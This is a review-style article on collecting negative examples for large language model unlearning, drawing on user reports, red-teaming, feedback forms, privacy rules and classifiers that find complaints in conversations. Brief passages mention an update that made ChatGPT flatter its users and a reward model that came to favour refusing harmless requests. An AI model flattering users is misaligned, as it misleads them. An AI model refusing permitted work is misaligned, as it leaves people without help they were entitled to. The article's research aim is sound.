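# User reports and red-teaming as sources of negative examples for unlearning

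## Negative examples and the claim that they are cheap

In large language model training, a negative example is a prompt paired with an output that the model should stop producing, while a positive example pairs a prompt with an output it should produce. Developers collect negative examples mainly from user reports and red-teaming. A user report is a deliberate signal that an output was bad, such as a thumbs-down, a form, or a legal request. In red-teaming, people or models try to make a system produce undesired outputs so that its developer can study and fix them.

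One use for such examples is unlearning, which is further training that makes a model less likely to produce given outputs or removes the influence of given training data. Yao, Xu and Liu, three researchers at ByteDance, argued in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) that negative examples cost much less to collect than the positive examples other training methods need, so a developer with little money should begin with them. Later authors have repeated the claim so often that it now reads like common knowledge, but there is very little evidence for it.

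### Examples, forget sets and RLHF

An output can be unwanted because it is harmful, reveals private information, is false, or breaks a developer's policy. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes examples of the first two. In one, a model asked how to get revenge on a friend suggested telling the friend's secrets and making her look bad in front of others. In the other, a model supplied an author's full name from a birthplace and a date of birth. The author was one of a set of fictitious people whom researchers invented to test for leaks without exposing anyone real. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a small model answering a question about obesity in China falsely put the country's population at over 2 billion. A model that continues a page of *Harry Potter* in the author's own words can break its developer's policy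 on copyrighted books even if the output harms no reader and states nothing false.

The policy case shows that the label depends on a decision as well as on the text. When a developer changes its rules, an output that used to be acceptable can become a negative example even though the model is the same. Even obvious categories have unclear boundaries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the word "unlearning", ask whether a model that should "forget" bomb-making must withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Someone has to decide this before anyone can count the negative examples or estimate their cost.

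An unlearning method takes two collections of examples. The forget set holds the negative examples. The retain set holds ordinary examples, which keep the model's other behaviour unchanged during the extra training. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as a sum of two terms, which training makes as small as possible by adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{Forget}(\mathcal{D}_f;\theta) + \lambda \, \text{Retain}(\mathcal{D}_r;\theta)$$

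Here $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set, $\mathcal{D}_r$ the retain set, and $\lambda$ a number that sets how heavily damage to ordinary behaviour counts.

The method against which Yao and colleagues set unlearning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate higher. In its full form it has three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, often ones that people wrote for the purpose. Then people compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each output a score $r$. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, give the standard form: the probability that people prefer output $y$ to output $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. In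 the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average score minus a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the first stage of this process, people write the positive examples. In the second, a person only has to choose between two outputs, and each choice yields both a positive example (the winner) and a negative one (the loser).

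### Two meanings of unlearning

Unlearning began as a problem of erasing data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on that data too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. A company can hardly retrain a large model from scratch for every request, so researchers looked for a procedure that would give the same result with less computation.

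In this meaning the forget set $F$ is an exactly specified part of the training data $D$, and the test of success is a comparison with a model that never saw it. Yoon and colleagues state the strict version as

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F}),$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on all the data, $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is a model trained without $F$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that the procedure can yield (training involves chance, so the same data can give slightly different models). Looser versions allow some distance between the two sides. The baseline stays the same.

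The second meaning concerns behaviour. The developer wants the model to stop producing a kind of output, and the examples represent that kind. Yao and colleagues state this aim explicitly and distinguish it from the traditional one. They want the new model's output on a bad prompt to differ as much as possible from the recorded bad output. The examples don't have to come from the model or its training data. A few thousand harmful answers from another source can represent harmfulness in general, provided that the training generalises to prompts that aren't in the examples.

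Bogen and colleagues call the first goal targeted removal and the second targeted suppression, and they show that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and still have a model that draws him, because such models generalise beyond their training examples. Suppression can also leave knowledge behind. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places most gradient-based methods, including Yao and colleagues', on the lowest of three levels of forgetting, where the outputs disappear under ordinary prompts but the knowledge may remain in the model's parameters. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that refusal alone does not establish removal.

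Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion, and they classify the method of Yao and colleagues as suppression of output likelihood. The distinction matters in practice when a model refuses every question about the forgotten material. Such a model looks successful by the suppression standard but can fail by the deletion standard, since a model retrained without the material might still answer some of those questions partly right.

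A user report or red-team find shows an output but seldom shows which training documents led to it, and Liu and colleagues note that tracing an output back to its sources is difficult and sometimes infeasible. Developers can therefore use these examples directly to suppress outputs, but they can't delete the data behind them until someone identifies it, as an author does when asking a company to remove a particular book. Unlearning may work especially well when developers know which training samples cause the misbehaviour, an advantage Yao and colleagues list, but a user's thumbs-down does not identify those samples.

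### The argument for cheapness

Yao and colleagues consider what a developer can do if it cannot afford RLHF. This developer has no budget for people to write good answers, little computing power, and no other model that could supply good answers.

Yao and colleagues argue that unlearning can train on negative examples alone, because stopping a bad output does not require knowing what a good one looks like. The training only has to push the model away from the recorded text. They accept that nothing then guides the model towards a helpful reply. On a harmful prompt, they expect at best a harmless answer, which may be an irrelevant sentence, a nonsensical string or blank space.

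The claim that the method needs "only negative examples" slightly overstates the savings, because it also needs a retain set, which Yao and colleagues call normal data. They found that this set should share the forget set's format, such as question-and-answer pairs or book text, because otherwise the model can learn to react to the format and ignore the content. Ordinary examples are easy to find, so the added expense is probably small. A more telling case is a variant in which they trained the model to answer harmful prompts with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it." That sentence is a positive example, but it took almost no effort to write because it didn't have to be informative or specific to the prompt, which are the requirements that make good answers expensive.

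The argument that negative examples are cheap is that users and internal red teams supply them, whereas positive examples often require hiring people to write them. This comparison varies both whether the output is good or bad and whether someone finds it or writes it. A developer can also find good outputs, for instance by asking people to pick the better of two, and red teamers have to be paid. User reports are free, but only to a company that already has a product and users. A complaint also becomes a usable negative example only after a judge (a person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) has confirmed it. A fair comparison would be between the full cost of a confirmed negative example and the full cost of a positive one.

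Yao and colleagues add that developers can largely automate the search for negative examples, "given the pretrained (i.e. unaligned) LLM", meaning a model that has not yet had training to make its outputs acceptable. The three such models that they tested gave harmful answers to roughly half of the harmful prompts, so a large share of automated attempts would produce valid, new negative examples. Alignment training makes failures rarer, so each one should then take more attempts to find. User reports, by contrast, come from products already in use, whose models have usually had that training. Automated search is therefore most productive before alignment training and user reports after it, and the argument does not say how cheap automated search is once a model has been aligned, or how cheap user reports are before then.

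Finally, Yao and colleagues argue that bad outputs often do far more damage than good outputs can make up for. Someone who asks a model hundreds of questions and gets one terrible answer may immediately stop trusting it. A developer short of resources should therefore stop bad outputs before working on helpfulness. This argument is reasonable for dangerous advice but weaker for mildly wrong answers, since a user who receives a blank reply also loses something. It would also persuade few companies whose customers pay for answers.

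### What the experiments measured

None of the experiments collected a negative example from a user or a red team. For harmful outputs, Yao and colleagues took question-and-answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. For false outputs, they used HaluEval, which is also public. They describe its questions as intentionally misleading, so these may differ from the questions that lead to ordinary complaints. For copyrighted text, they bought *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* as an e-book, trained the models on it, and then had them unlearn it.

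On a single graphics processor, the unlearning method that Yao and colleagues tested took about 2% of the computing time of full RLHF. This figure leaves out the work of gathering examples, because both methods used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that was ready to download. Yao and colleagues call positive examples "expensively collected" but give no price for either kind. They don't report wages, hours, or how many reports a team must read to find a valid one. Their choice of dataset also slightly weakens the claim that negative examples are cheaper, since the examples for both methods came from the same collection.

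The claim that negative examples are cheap therefore remains untested, though it may be true. Pressing a thumbs-down plausibly takes less effort than writing a good answer to a medical question, but these experiments could not measure how much of that advantage remains after someone checks and sorts the reports and removes duplicates.

### How the claim spread

The wording of the claim changed between versions. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop paper, Yao and co-authors wrote that negative examples are cheaper than high-quality ones "that require human effort". The longer paper named red-teaming and user reporting as the sources and strengthened "cheaper" to "much easier and cheaper". The version published at NeurIPS in 2024 kept that phrase almost unchanged. Yao and colleagues' slides describe negative samples as "easy to collect by auto red teaming", without mentioning users.

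Liu and colleagues repeated the claim almost word for word in a passage on reinforcement learning in their 2024 survey. They wrote that collecting negative samples through user reporting or internal red-teaming is much easier than collecting positive ones, which often requires hiring people. They offered no new evidence, and because Yao, Xu and Yang Liu co-wrote both papers, the survey does not independently confirm the 2023 paper's claim. A table in the survey may help explain why nobody noticed the gap. It records how some twenty unlearning studies assessed efficiency, and its entries cover running time, memory or the kind of model access a method needs, but not the cost of obtaining the forget set.

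A later survey, *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024), repeats the point about user reporting and red-teaming almost word for word. Another, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), credits it to Yao and colleagues and one other paper. Feng and colleagues used the point partly to motivate their own method in a 2026 ICML paper, and they again tested on ready-made datasets.

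Feng and colleagues drew 150 random groups of 32 negative examples and had a Llama 2 model unlearn each group separately. Unlearning some groups brought the model's outputs closer to human preferences, while unlearning others made them worse. In a further analysis, most individual examples had an estimated benefit near zero, and a small number accounted for most of the gain. If that pattern holds for user reports, which are likely to be messier than a curated dataset, the cost of an average negative example is a poor guide to the cost of a useful one. They also found that adding positive examples improved their method, and concluded that knowing "what to unlearn" is insufficient without learning what to generate.

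### From discovery to correction

Suppose a user receives the advice about taking revenge on a friend and presses thumbs-down. A judge confirms that the answer breaks the developer's policy, and an engineer removes personal details and merges the report with similar ones. The engineer puts the prompt and output in a forget set, adds a retain set of ordinary questions, and trains the model further. Testers then ask about revenge in different words, and about quarrels between friends in general, to check that the model has stopped giving the bad advice and can still give good advice. If both checks succeed, the developer releases the corrected model. Until then, a filter may have to block the answer.

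## What users report and how it reaches developers

A thumbs-down on bad advice is the simplest kind of user report. Users can also fill in a longer form, ask a company to correct or erase false statements about them, or complain to a regulator or a court. Outside researchers report flaws they find by testing. A developer needs the prompt and the output to turn a report into a negative example, and usually also needs the earlier conversation and the model version to reproduce the failure. Some channels deliver most of this automatically, while others may deliver only a screenshot.

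### What a thumbs-down sends

In a typical chat product, the user clicks an icon near the answer to open a small form with a list of reasons and a text box. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* encourages people who mark an answer as bad to pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", because this makes the rating easier to understand. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* also asks anyone who notices a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) to press thumbs-down and explain.

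Rating a response usually sends the developer the conversation along with the vote. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the whole conversation, along with the user's style and preference settings, and may train on this material. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat.

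Reports that include the whole conversation are convenient for making negative examples, because an answer can go wrong over something the user wrote much earlier, and a developer who had only the last prompt might never reproduce the failure. But someone has to strip out the large amount of ordinary talk and private detail that comes with one bad answer. The problem is larger in products that work with documents. For Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about files that users upload, Google collects the sources and uploads with the prompts and outputs. When people report an answer from Gemini inside Google's office software, Google adds the context documents and emails to the report, so a complaint about a bad summary of a contract could include the contract itself.

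A rating can also change who may read a conversation. Google says in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that human reviewers don't read answers from Ask Photos, a feature for asking questions about one's own pictures, unless the user gives feedback or in rare cases to address abuse or harm. Similarly, Google says in *What happens when you send feedback* that Gemini Notebook content does not directly train its foundation models unless the user gives feedback. In products with such rules, reviewers may see many failures but few of the ordinary answers they would need to judge how common those failures are.

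Companies keep user feedback for different lengths of time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives five years for feedback and bug reports, while an older version, *How long do you store personal data?*, gave ten. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them for breaking its usage policy, so a failure that a user reports can remain available for much longer than one that a classifier finds. As of March 2025, Google kept Gemini conversations that human reviewers had examined, along with related feedback, for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original (Google, 2025). OpenAI's description of how it trains on feedback gives no retention period.

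Companies also separate a report from the person who made it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback, and Google kept reviewed conversations apart from the user's account. This protects users but makes it hard for a reviewer to ask what the user meant.

There is a gap in reports from business customers. OpenAI does not train on their data by default. In its Playground, where programmers try out models, a thumbs-down button appears only if the account owner has given OpenAI permission to collect feedback. Anthropic's commercial terms are looser, since a rating from a business user allows training. The stored record includes "model settings", which may identify the model version. However, owners of team and enterprise accounts can switch the rating button off. Google's office customers can rate answers in Gemini Notebook, but Google does not train on their material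 or let human reviewers read it. User reports therefore probably underrepresent failures in legal, financial or medical work.

Some evidence suggests that ratings reach training. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how OpenAI used reports of false answers from ChatGPT to train reward models, which helped GPT-4 state fewer falsehoods than its predecessor. This only partly supports the idea that a company can collect complaints and train on them directly, because OpenAI used RLHF and combined the reports with additional comparisons that people had labelled.

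### Who rates answers and who does not

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% had rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 62.9% had judged a regenerated answer against the original, and 29.0% had written a comment. Overall, 84.2% had used at least one of these features.

These figures are much too high to represent ChatGPT users in general, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn against generalising from them. They wanted to hear from people who had given feedback, so they advertised in forums for active ChatGPT users and, on the recruitment site Prolific, screened candidates with questions about chatbot use and feedback. Respondents also described their habits from memory. More than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which is hard to believe of ordinary users.

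The answers from people who had never given feedback are more useful. Of the 78 who gave a reason, 27 had not known that they could give feedback, and another 7 had not known how. A further 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and had felt no need. Only one person was dissatisfied but thought that feedback would change nothing. The group is small, but a clearer interface might help the 44% who had not known that they could give feedback or how to do it.

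The survey also suggests which failures users comment on. Respondents who had written comments picked their motives from a list, and each person's main motive counted for more in the scores. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159, reporting a technical problem scored 74, and expressing social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of the named motives. If comments in general follow this pattern, developers will receive many examples of bugs and wrong answers and fewer of bias or harm. The survey doesn't establish whether respondents rarely saw harmful answers or saw them and didn't report them.

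Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. A collection of reports may therefore overrepresent the problems of frequent and experienced users. Only 17 of the 152 people who wrote a comment received any follow-up. About a fifth of all respondents had shared feedback somewhere else, most often on X, while 10 had contacted OpenAI directly, for example by email. A complaint on social media becomes a negative example only if someone at the company finds it, and even then the earlier conversation is usually missing.

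### Faults in the forms

Even after a user finds the feedback button, the form it opens can still lose the report or make it less clear. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied these forms in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between researchers in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 8, including Yelp's AI assistant and an AI feature on Tripadvisor, had no dedicated way to give feedback on those features. They compared the other 32: ten dedicated tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, five shopping features, eleven features in other websites and apps, and six of eBay's own features.

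Next, 24 eBay employees, including product managers, designers, engineers and lawyers, assessed a smaller set of 12 products. Each employee rated three, so products averaged about six raters. They used a four-point scale for 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find the starting point and whether the wording was clear. Neither the dedicated AI tools nor the shopping features scored higher overall.

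Finally, 13 eBay users tested a prototype form in one-hour video interviews and received $50 each. The researchers asked them to imagine a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and show how they would report it to eBay.

The testers readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed dangerous or technical, some instead searched the menus for a reporting option or customer support. Some had assumed that the thumbs only recorded a vote. The lists of reasons in existing products always included poor quality but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those options on a second level of the menu. Legal reports usually required more steps and more reading. The failures developers most need to hear about may therefore be the hardest to report, which could be one cause of the low score for ethical concerns in the ChatGPT survey.

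The wording of the reasons also caused problems. The eBay raters found it hard to separate "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and they objected to labels such as "overactive refusal". Testers mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment. Testers who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and many doubted that they could recognise a breach of copyright or privacy law. A developer who sorts reports by these labels would reproduce this confusion in the forget set.

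Some eBay features return a written answer and recommended listings together. People disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below such a response applied to the text, the listings or the whole feature, so a developer can't tell from a thumbs-down alone which output to suppress.

Frik and colleagues also found products that asked for both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback, or none, on the phone. Most products did not explain who would see a report, how the company would use it, or which data would go with it. Users usually saw any explanation only after clicking thumbs up or down, and in some cases that click had already sent the vote. Many testers expected the company to receive the answer and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned that it might also collect data they had not entered, such as their location or purchase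 history.

Almost all the products asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. This supports Yao and colleagues' view that complaints are easy to collect, though companies have designed their forms to attract them. Forms that invited praise as actively might also collect many positive examples.

The researchers recommend placing high-contrast thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons with a bold label directly below a single piece of generated content. The form should offer six to eight reasons plus "Other", let users choose several, and include a reasonably sized comment box. These details should be optional, because people who think they are required may leave without even voting. The testers' confusion led the researchers to propose three broader reasons: "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy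 issue". They advise companies to keep the harm categories even if few people choose them, and to add a separate "Report a problem" link for users who think a thumbs-down isn't serious enough.

The researchers also recommend making the form the same on phones and on the web, giving users five to ten seconds to take a report back, and explaining next to the submit button who can see the data. They advise against a screenshot tool unless the conversation record is insufficient, since many testers said they probably wouldn't use one.

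Most of this advice is sensible, but the study did not test whether it produces better negative examples. The testers reported imaginary problems in a mock-up while a researcher watched. All of them used eBay, all the raters worked there, and the company either employed the researchers or funded their work. Nobody measured how many more reports the new form would bring in, or what share of them a judge would confirm as valid and new. Making details optional probably increases the number of reports but reduces the information in each. A vote without details can also be used maliciously or reward the wrong behavior. In 2025, OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs ratings as one cause of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

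### Complaints about a person

Users rate bad answers that they have seen themselves. If a model describes someone falsely, that person has a harder time reporting it, because the false description can appear in strangers' conversations.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened. The story also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. These true details made the accusation more believable and tied it to him.

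In March 2025 noyb, a European privacy group, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken the General Data Protection Regulation's rule that personal data must be accurate. ITdaily reported that noyb also accused the company of giving people too few ways to correct false information about themselves. Confirmed breaches can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

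If Holmen had only pressed thumbs-down, OpenAI could have grouped his feedback with many others' or ignored it. A legal complaint comes from a named person and involves an authority that can demand an answer. It also requires a broader fix. A developer can address a rating by making one recorded output less likely, but Holmen needs ChatGPT not to repeat the accusation in any conversation about him, however the question is worded. In remarks quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he said he was most scared that someone could read the output and believe it.

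According to the BBC, OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. The update may well have fixed the answer to Holmen's original question, but other questions could still lead the newer models to accuse him, and OpenAI would have to test many such questions to establish that they don't. The response also shows why a report needs to include the model version. noyb gave reporters a screenshot of the exchange, but a screenshot can preserve the prompt and output without giving an engineer enough information to reproduce them.

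It is unclear what a developer could delete in such a case. The model appears to have invented the murder story, so it was probably not in any training document. The true details presumably came from the training data, but removing them might not stop the model from inventing a crime for a name it has little information about. Suppressing the accusation seems more practical, though a regulator may not accept that as a sufficient correction of personal data.

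Companies handle these requests separately from ratings. OpenAI lists privacy requests among its users' privacy controls, and Google has a "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each Gemini answer on the web. Google also has a form called *AI Legal Complaint* for features such as video summaries, where people identify themselves, the feature at fault and the location of the dispute. The form states that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Staff evaluate the complaint against the company's rules on removing content. A legal request therefore depends on the identifying information that companies detach from ratings. A company could respond by blocking one answer without giving the example to the people who train the model, and the complaint would then do nothing for others in Holmen's position.

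### Reports from outside researchers

A researcher who finds a security hole in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Many companies pay for such reports. The same practice can work for AI models, but a researcher's report needs more detail than a user's. A useful report documents a pattern by listing the prompts, the share of attempts that produced the bad output, the model version and the test dates, which don't fit well in a form attached to a single answer. The share matters because the same prompt can produce different outputs, so an engineer who tries it once and gets a harmless answer may wrongly dismiss the report.

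A skilled researcher's report can be as useful as many individual complaints because it gives the developer related prompts, some for the forget set and others to hold back for testing whether the fix generalises. It also takes more skilled time to produce, whether or not the researcher is paid.

OpenAI experimented with open-ended reporting when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a contest, running through December of that year, in which users could write freely about possible real-world risks and harms. Winners received $500 in OpenAI API credit, though the prize alone doesn't show how much each confirmed negative example cost.

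Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the channels have since narrowed from free-form submissions to comment windows, and then to single buttons used for RLHF. Button presses are easier to count and train on, but they are a poor way to learn about kinds of failure the company has not thought of. Outside researchers are especially well placed to find these failures.

### Which legal duties apply now

The data protection rules behind noyb's complaint already apply. The European Union's AI Act adds duties to monitor systems after their release, but only some of these are in force.

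The Act requires post-market monitoring of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Frik and colleagues summarise the rule as requiring providers to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime, and they suggest that user feedback could help companies comply. Amendments have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities, but this requirement will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

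The Act already imposes a different incident duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these providers to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to people's health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Very few thumbs-downs will involve such incidents, and to meet the duty a company has to find them among many complaints about tone and accuracy. This is harder if its feedback form has no option for harm, or if users with serious complaints never think to use the thumbs buttons.

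## Complaints found in ordinary conversations

Many users who get a bad answer complain in their next message instead of pressing a feedback button or filling in a form. For example, someone who asked for a yes or no and received a full sentence might reply "I said YES or NO only" (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026). This is implicit feedback, in which the developer infers dissatisfaction from what the user writes or does next, without a rating or a report. The complaint is already in the developer's logs beside the prompt and the answer, so the user doesn't have to report it separately. The developer still has to work out which messages are complaints and which complaints are justified.

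### From a follow-up to a label

A user's message often contains both a new request and a reaction to the previous answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used these reactions in *Reading Between the Lines* to study Cider Chat, a coding assistant used by Google's own programmers. A language model rated every message except the first in each conversation, which has no earlier answer to react to. The five-point scale ran from extremely negative to extremely positive, and each rating became a label for the answer just before the message. If a programmer writes "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", a developer can keep the preceding answer and its prompt as a candidate negative example.

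Programmers often paste error messages into the chat, and the model tended to mistake these for annoyance. When it rated a message as negative, a second prompt separated the person's own words from the machine's output, and the model then rated only the person's words. This step prevents false alarms but probably also discards some real failures. If a programmer runs the suggested code and pastes the resulting error without comment, the error is good evidence that the code is wrong, but the message contains none of the programmer's own words for the model to rate.

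Sentiment can also miss calm corrections. An early study, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), sorted messages by what the user does. A user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and explain the fix, point out an error without explaining it, ask for something that was missing, or praise the answer. These categories matter when choosing negative examples, because a user who writes "That's incorrect" is rejecting the answer, while one who asks for a missing detail may have received an answer that was mostly right. The categories also help a model find feedback. When the researchers asked a model to find signs of satisfaction without giving it any categories, it returned 693 passages, and none matched the ones a person had marked.

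Many messages remain unclear, and the safest course is to drop them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, told their classifier to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence, and later discarded most of the neutral cases. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding failures in the work of AI agents, uses a numerical cut-off. Each sign of dissatisfaction $s$ has a weight $w_s$, and the system computes

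$$c = \max_s \; w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s,$$

where $\text{conf}_s$ is the confidence that the sign is present. A thumbs-down has weight 1.0, while signs in the user's language, such as rephrasing or an abrupt change of topic, have weight 0.8 or 0.5. The system passes a conversation on for diagnosis if $c$ reaches 0.7 or if it contains an explicit signal. Because the formula takes the largest value and doesn't add them up, a sign with weight 0.5 can never trigger a diagnosis, and neither can five of them together.

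### More complaints than ratings

Nam and colleagues drew a random sample of 372 programmers who had each made more than ten requests. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, they wrote about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%, roughly one rating for every two people. This is compatible with the earlier survey in which 76% of ChatGPT users said they had rated an answer, because someone who rates only one answer in several hundred would still say yes.

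The classifier found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the rate at which users left ratings. About 7% of messages, or some 2,500, were negative. The number of separate failures is probably smaller, because a frustrated programmer may complain about the same bug several times. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones.

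To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category. The automatic label matched their judgment in 75% of cases overall and in 85% of the negative ones, which is good enough for a first filter. The neutral labels are a concern because only 75% of them matched, and they covered about three quarters of all messages. If the same error rate held throughout, the classifier wrongly labeled nearly 7,000 messages neutral, far more than it labeled negative. Some of these would be praise, and a sample of 50 is small, but the method could easily miss more complaints than it finds.

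Estimates of how often people complain depend heavily on what counts as a complaint. Peng and colleagues ran a classifier on 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and it marked 17% as negative, 82% as neutral and 1% as positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, also used WildChat but found that 26.5% of all user messages were renewed attempts with feedback. Leaving out opening messages, as Peng and colleagues did, raises that figure to about 36%. The Meta category includes messages that only refine a request or add a clarification, whereas Peng and colleagues required criticism or a reference to something wrong or missing. A developer who adopts the broader definition will collect about twice as many candidate negative examples, but many will be answers to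 questions that the user had not yet asked clearly.

All these studies found far more complaints than praise. Don-Yehiya and co-authors extracted about 15 negative examples for each positive one, and suggested that users correct a model to get a better answer but gain nothing by thanking it. This finding is some of the best support so far for Yao and colleagues' claim that negative examples are easier to collect, but it applies only to outputs that users comment on. Many of the answers that drew no comment were presumably good, and a developer could look for positive examples among them.

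### How well classifiers find complaints

The 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured errors in automatic feedback extraction. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models. After offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained feedback. There were 101 cases of feedback in all, and only 9 were praise. An automatic extractor flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, of which 58 were correct. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were really feedback) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of real feedback that it found) was 0.58.

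The researchers ran this extractor on the whole collection and got 173,859 examples. If the precision stayed the same, fewer than 75,000 of them were real feedback. The researchers say that many of the apparent mistakes were debatable. For instance, one user asked a chatbot how it worked, received a general description, and then asked whether he could build one on his own computer. The extractor labeled this a request for missing information, but the human reader considered it a new question.

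The extractor ran on Mixtral, an open model from 2023, and later models may do better. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations and tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, with an improved prompt. Its precision was 61%, but its recall was only 36%. Peng and colleagues used a still newer model and report high accuracy on negative messages after inspecting a sample by hand, but they do not report how many complaints the model missed.

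In all these tests, the standard was another person's reading of the message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used a harder standard, labels from the users themselves, who reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases in English conversations. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would get about 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%. The best detectors that read the users' messages scored at most about 33%, or 15 percentage points above random guessing. Users' messages therefore contain some signs of dissatisfaction, but much of it may never show in the text. Comparing each message with the same user's previous one showed some promise, since it could reveal a change in tone that isn't visible in a single message.

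### Complaints about good answers

A correctly identified complaint can still be unfair. When a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user may object, and a simple pipeline would mark the refusal as a negative example. Peng and colleagues used a model to check complaints about refusals and corrected about 572 labels, out of a final dataset of 186,000 examples.

These few labels had a large effect. The researchers trained a reward model on the dataset and tested whether it preferred a refusal when the request was sensitive. It did so in 90.4% of cases with the corrected labels, but in only 28.5% without the correction. The correction also lowered the score on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the researchers don't discuss. The uncorrected model apparently favoured answering almost anything, and the corrected one favoured refusing somewhat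 too often. These results come from one small model, but they show that errors in 0.3% of the labels can matter if they all push in the same direction.

Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thanked models for complying with requests they should have refused. A developer who relies on users' reactions could therefore miss harmful answers that belong in the forget set. Refusals made up under 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Most complaints in these collections concerned unsatisfactory answers, so a developer can check the few refusals separately without losing much data.

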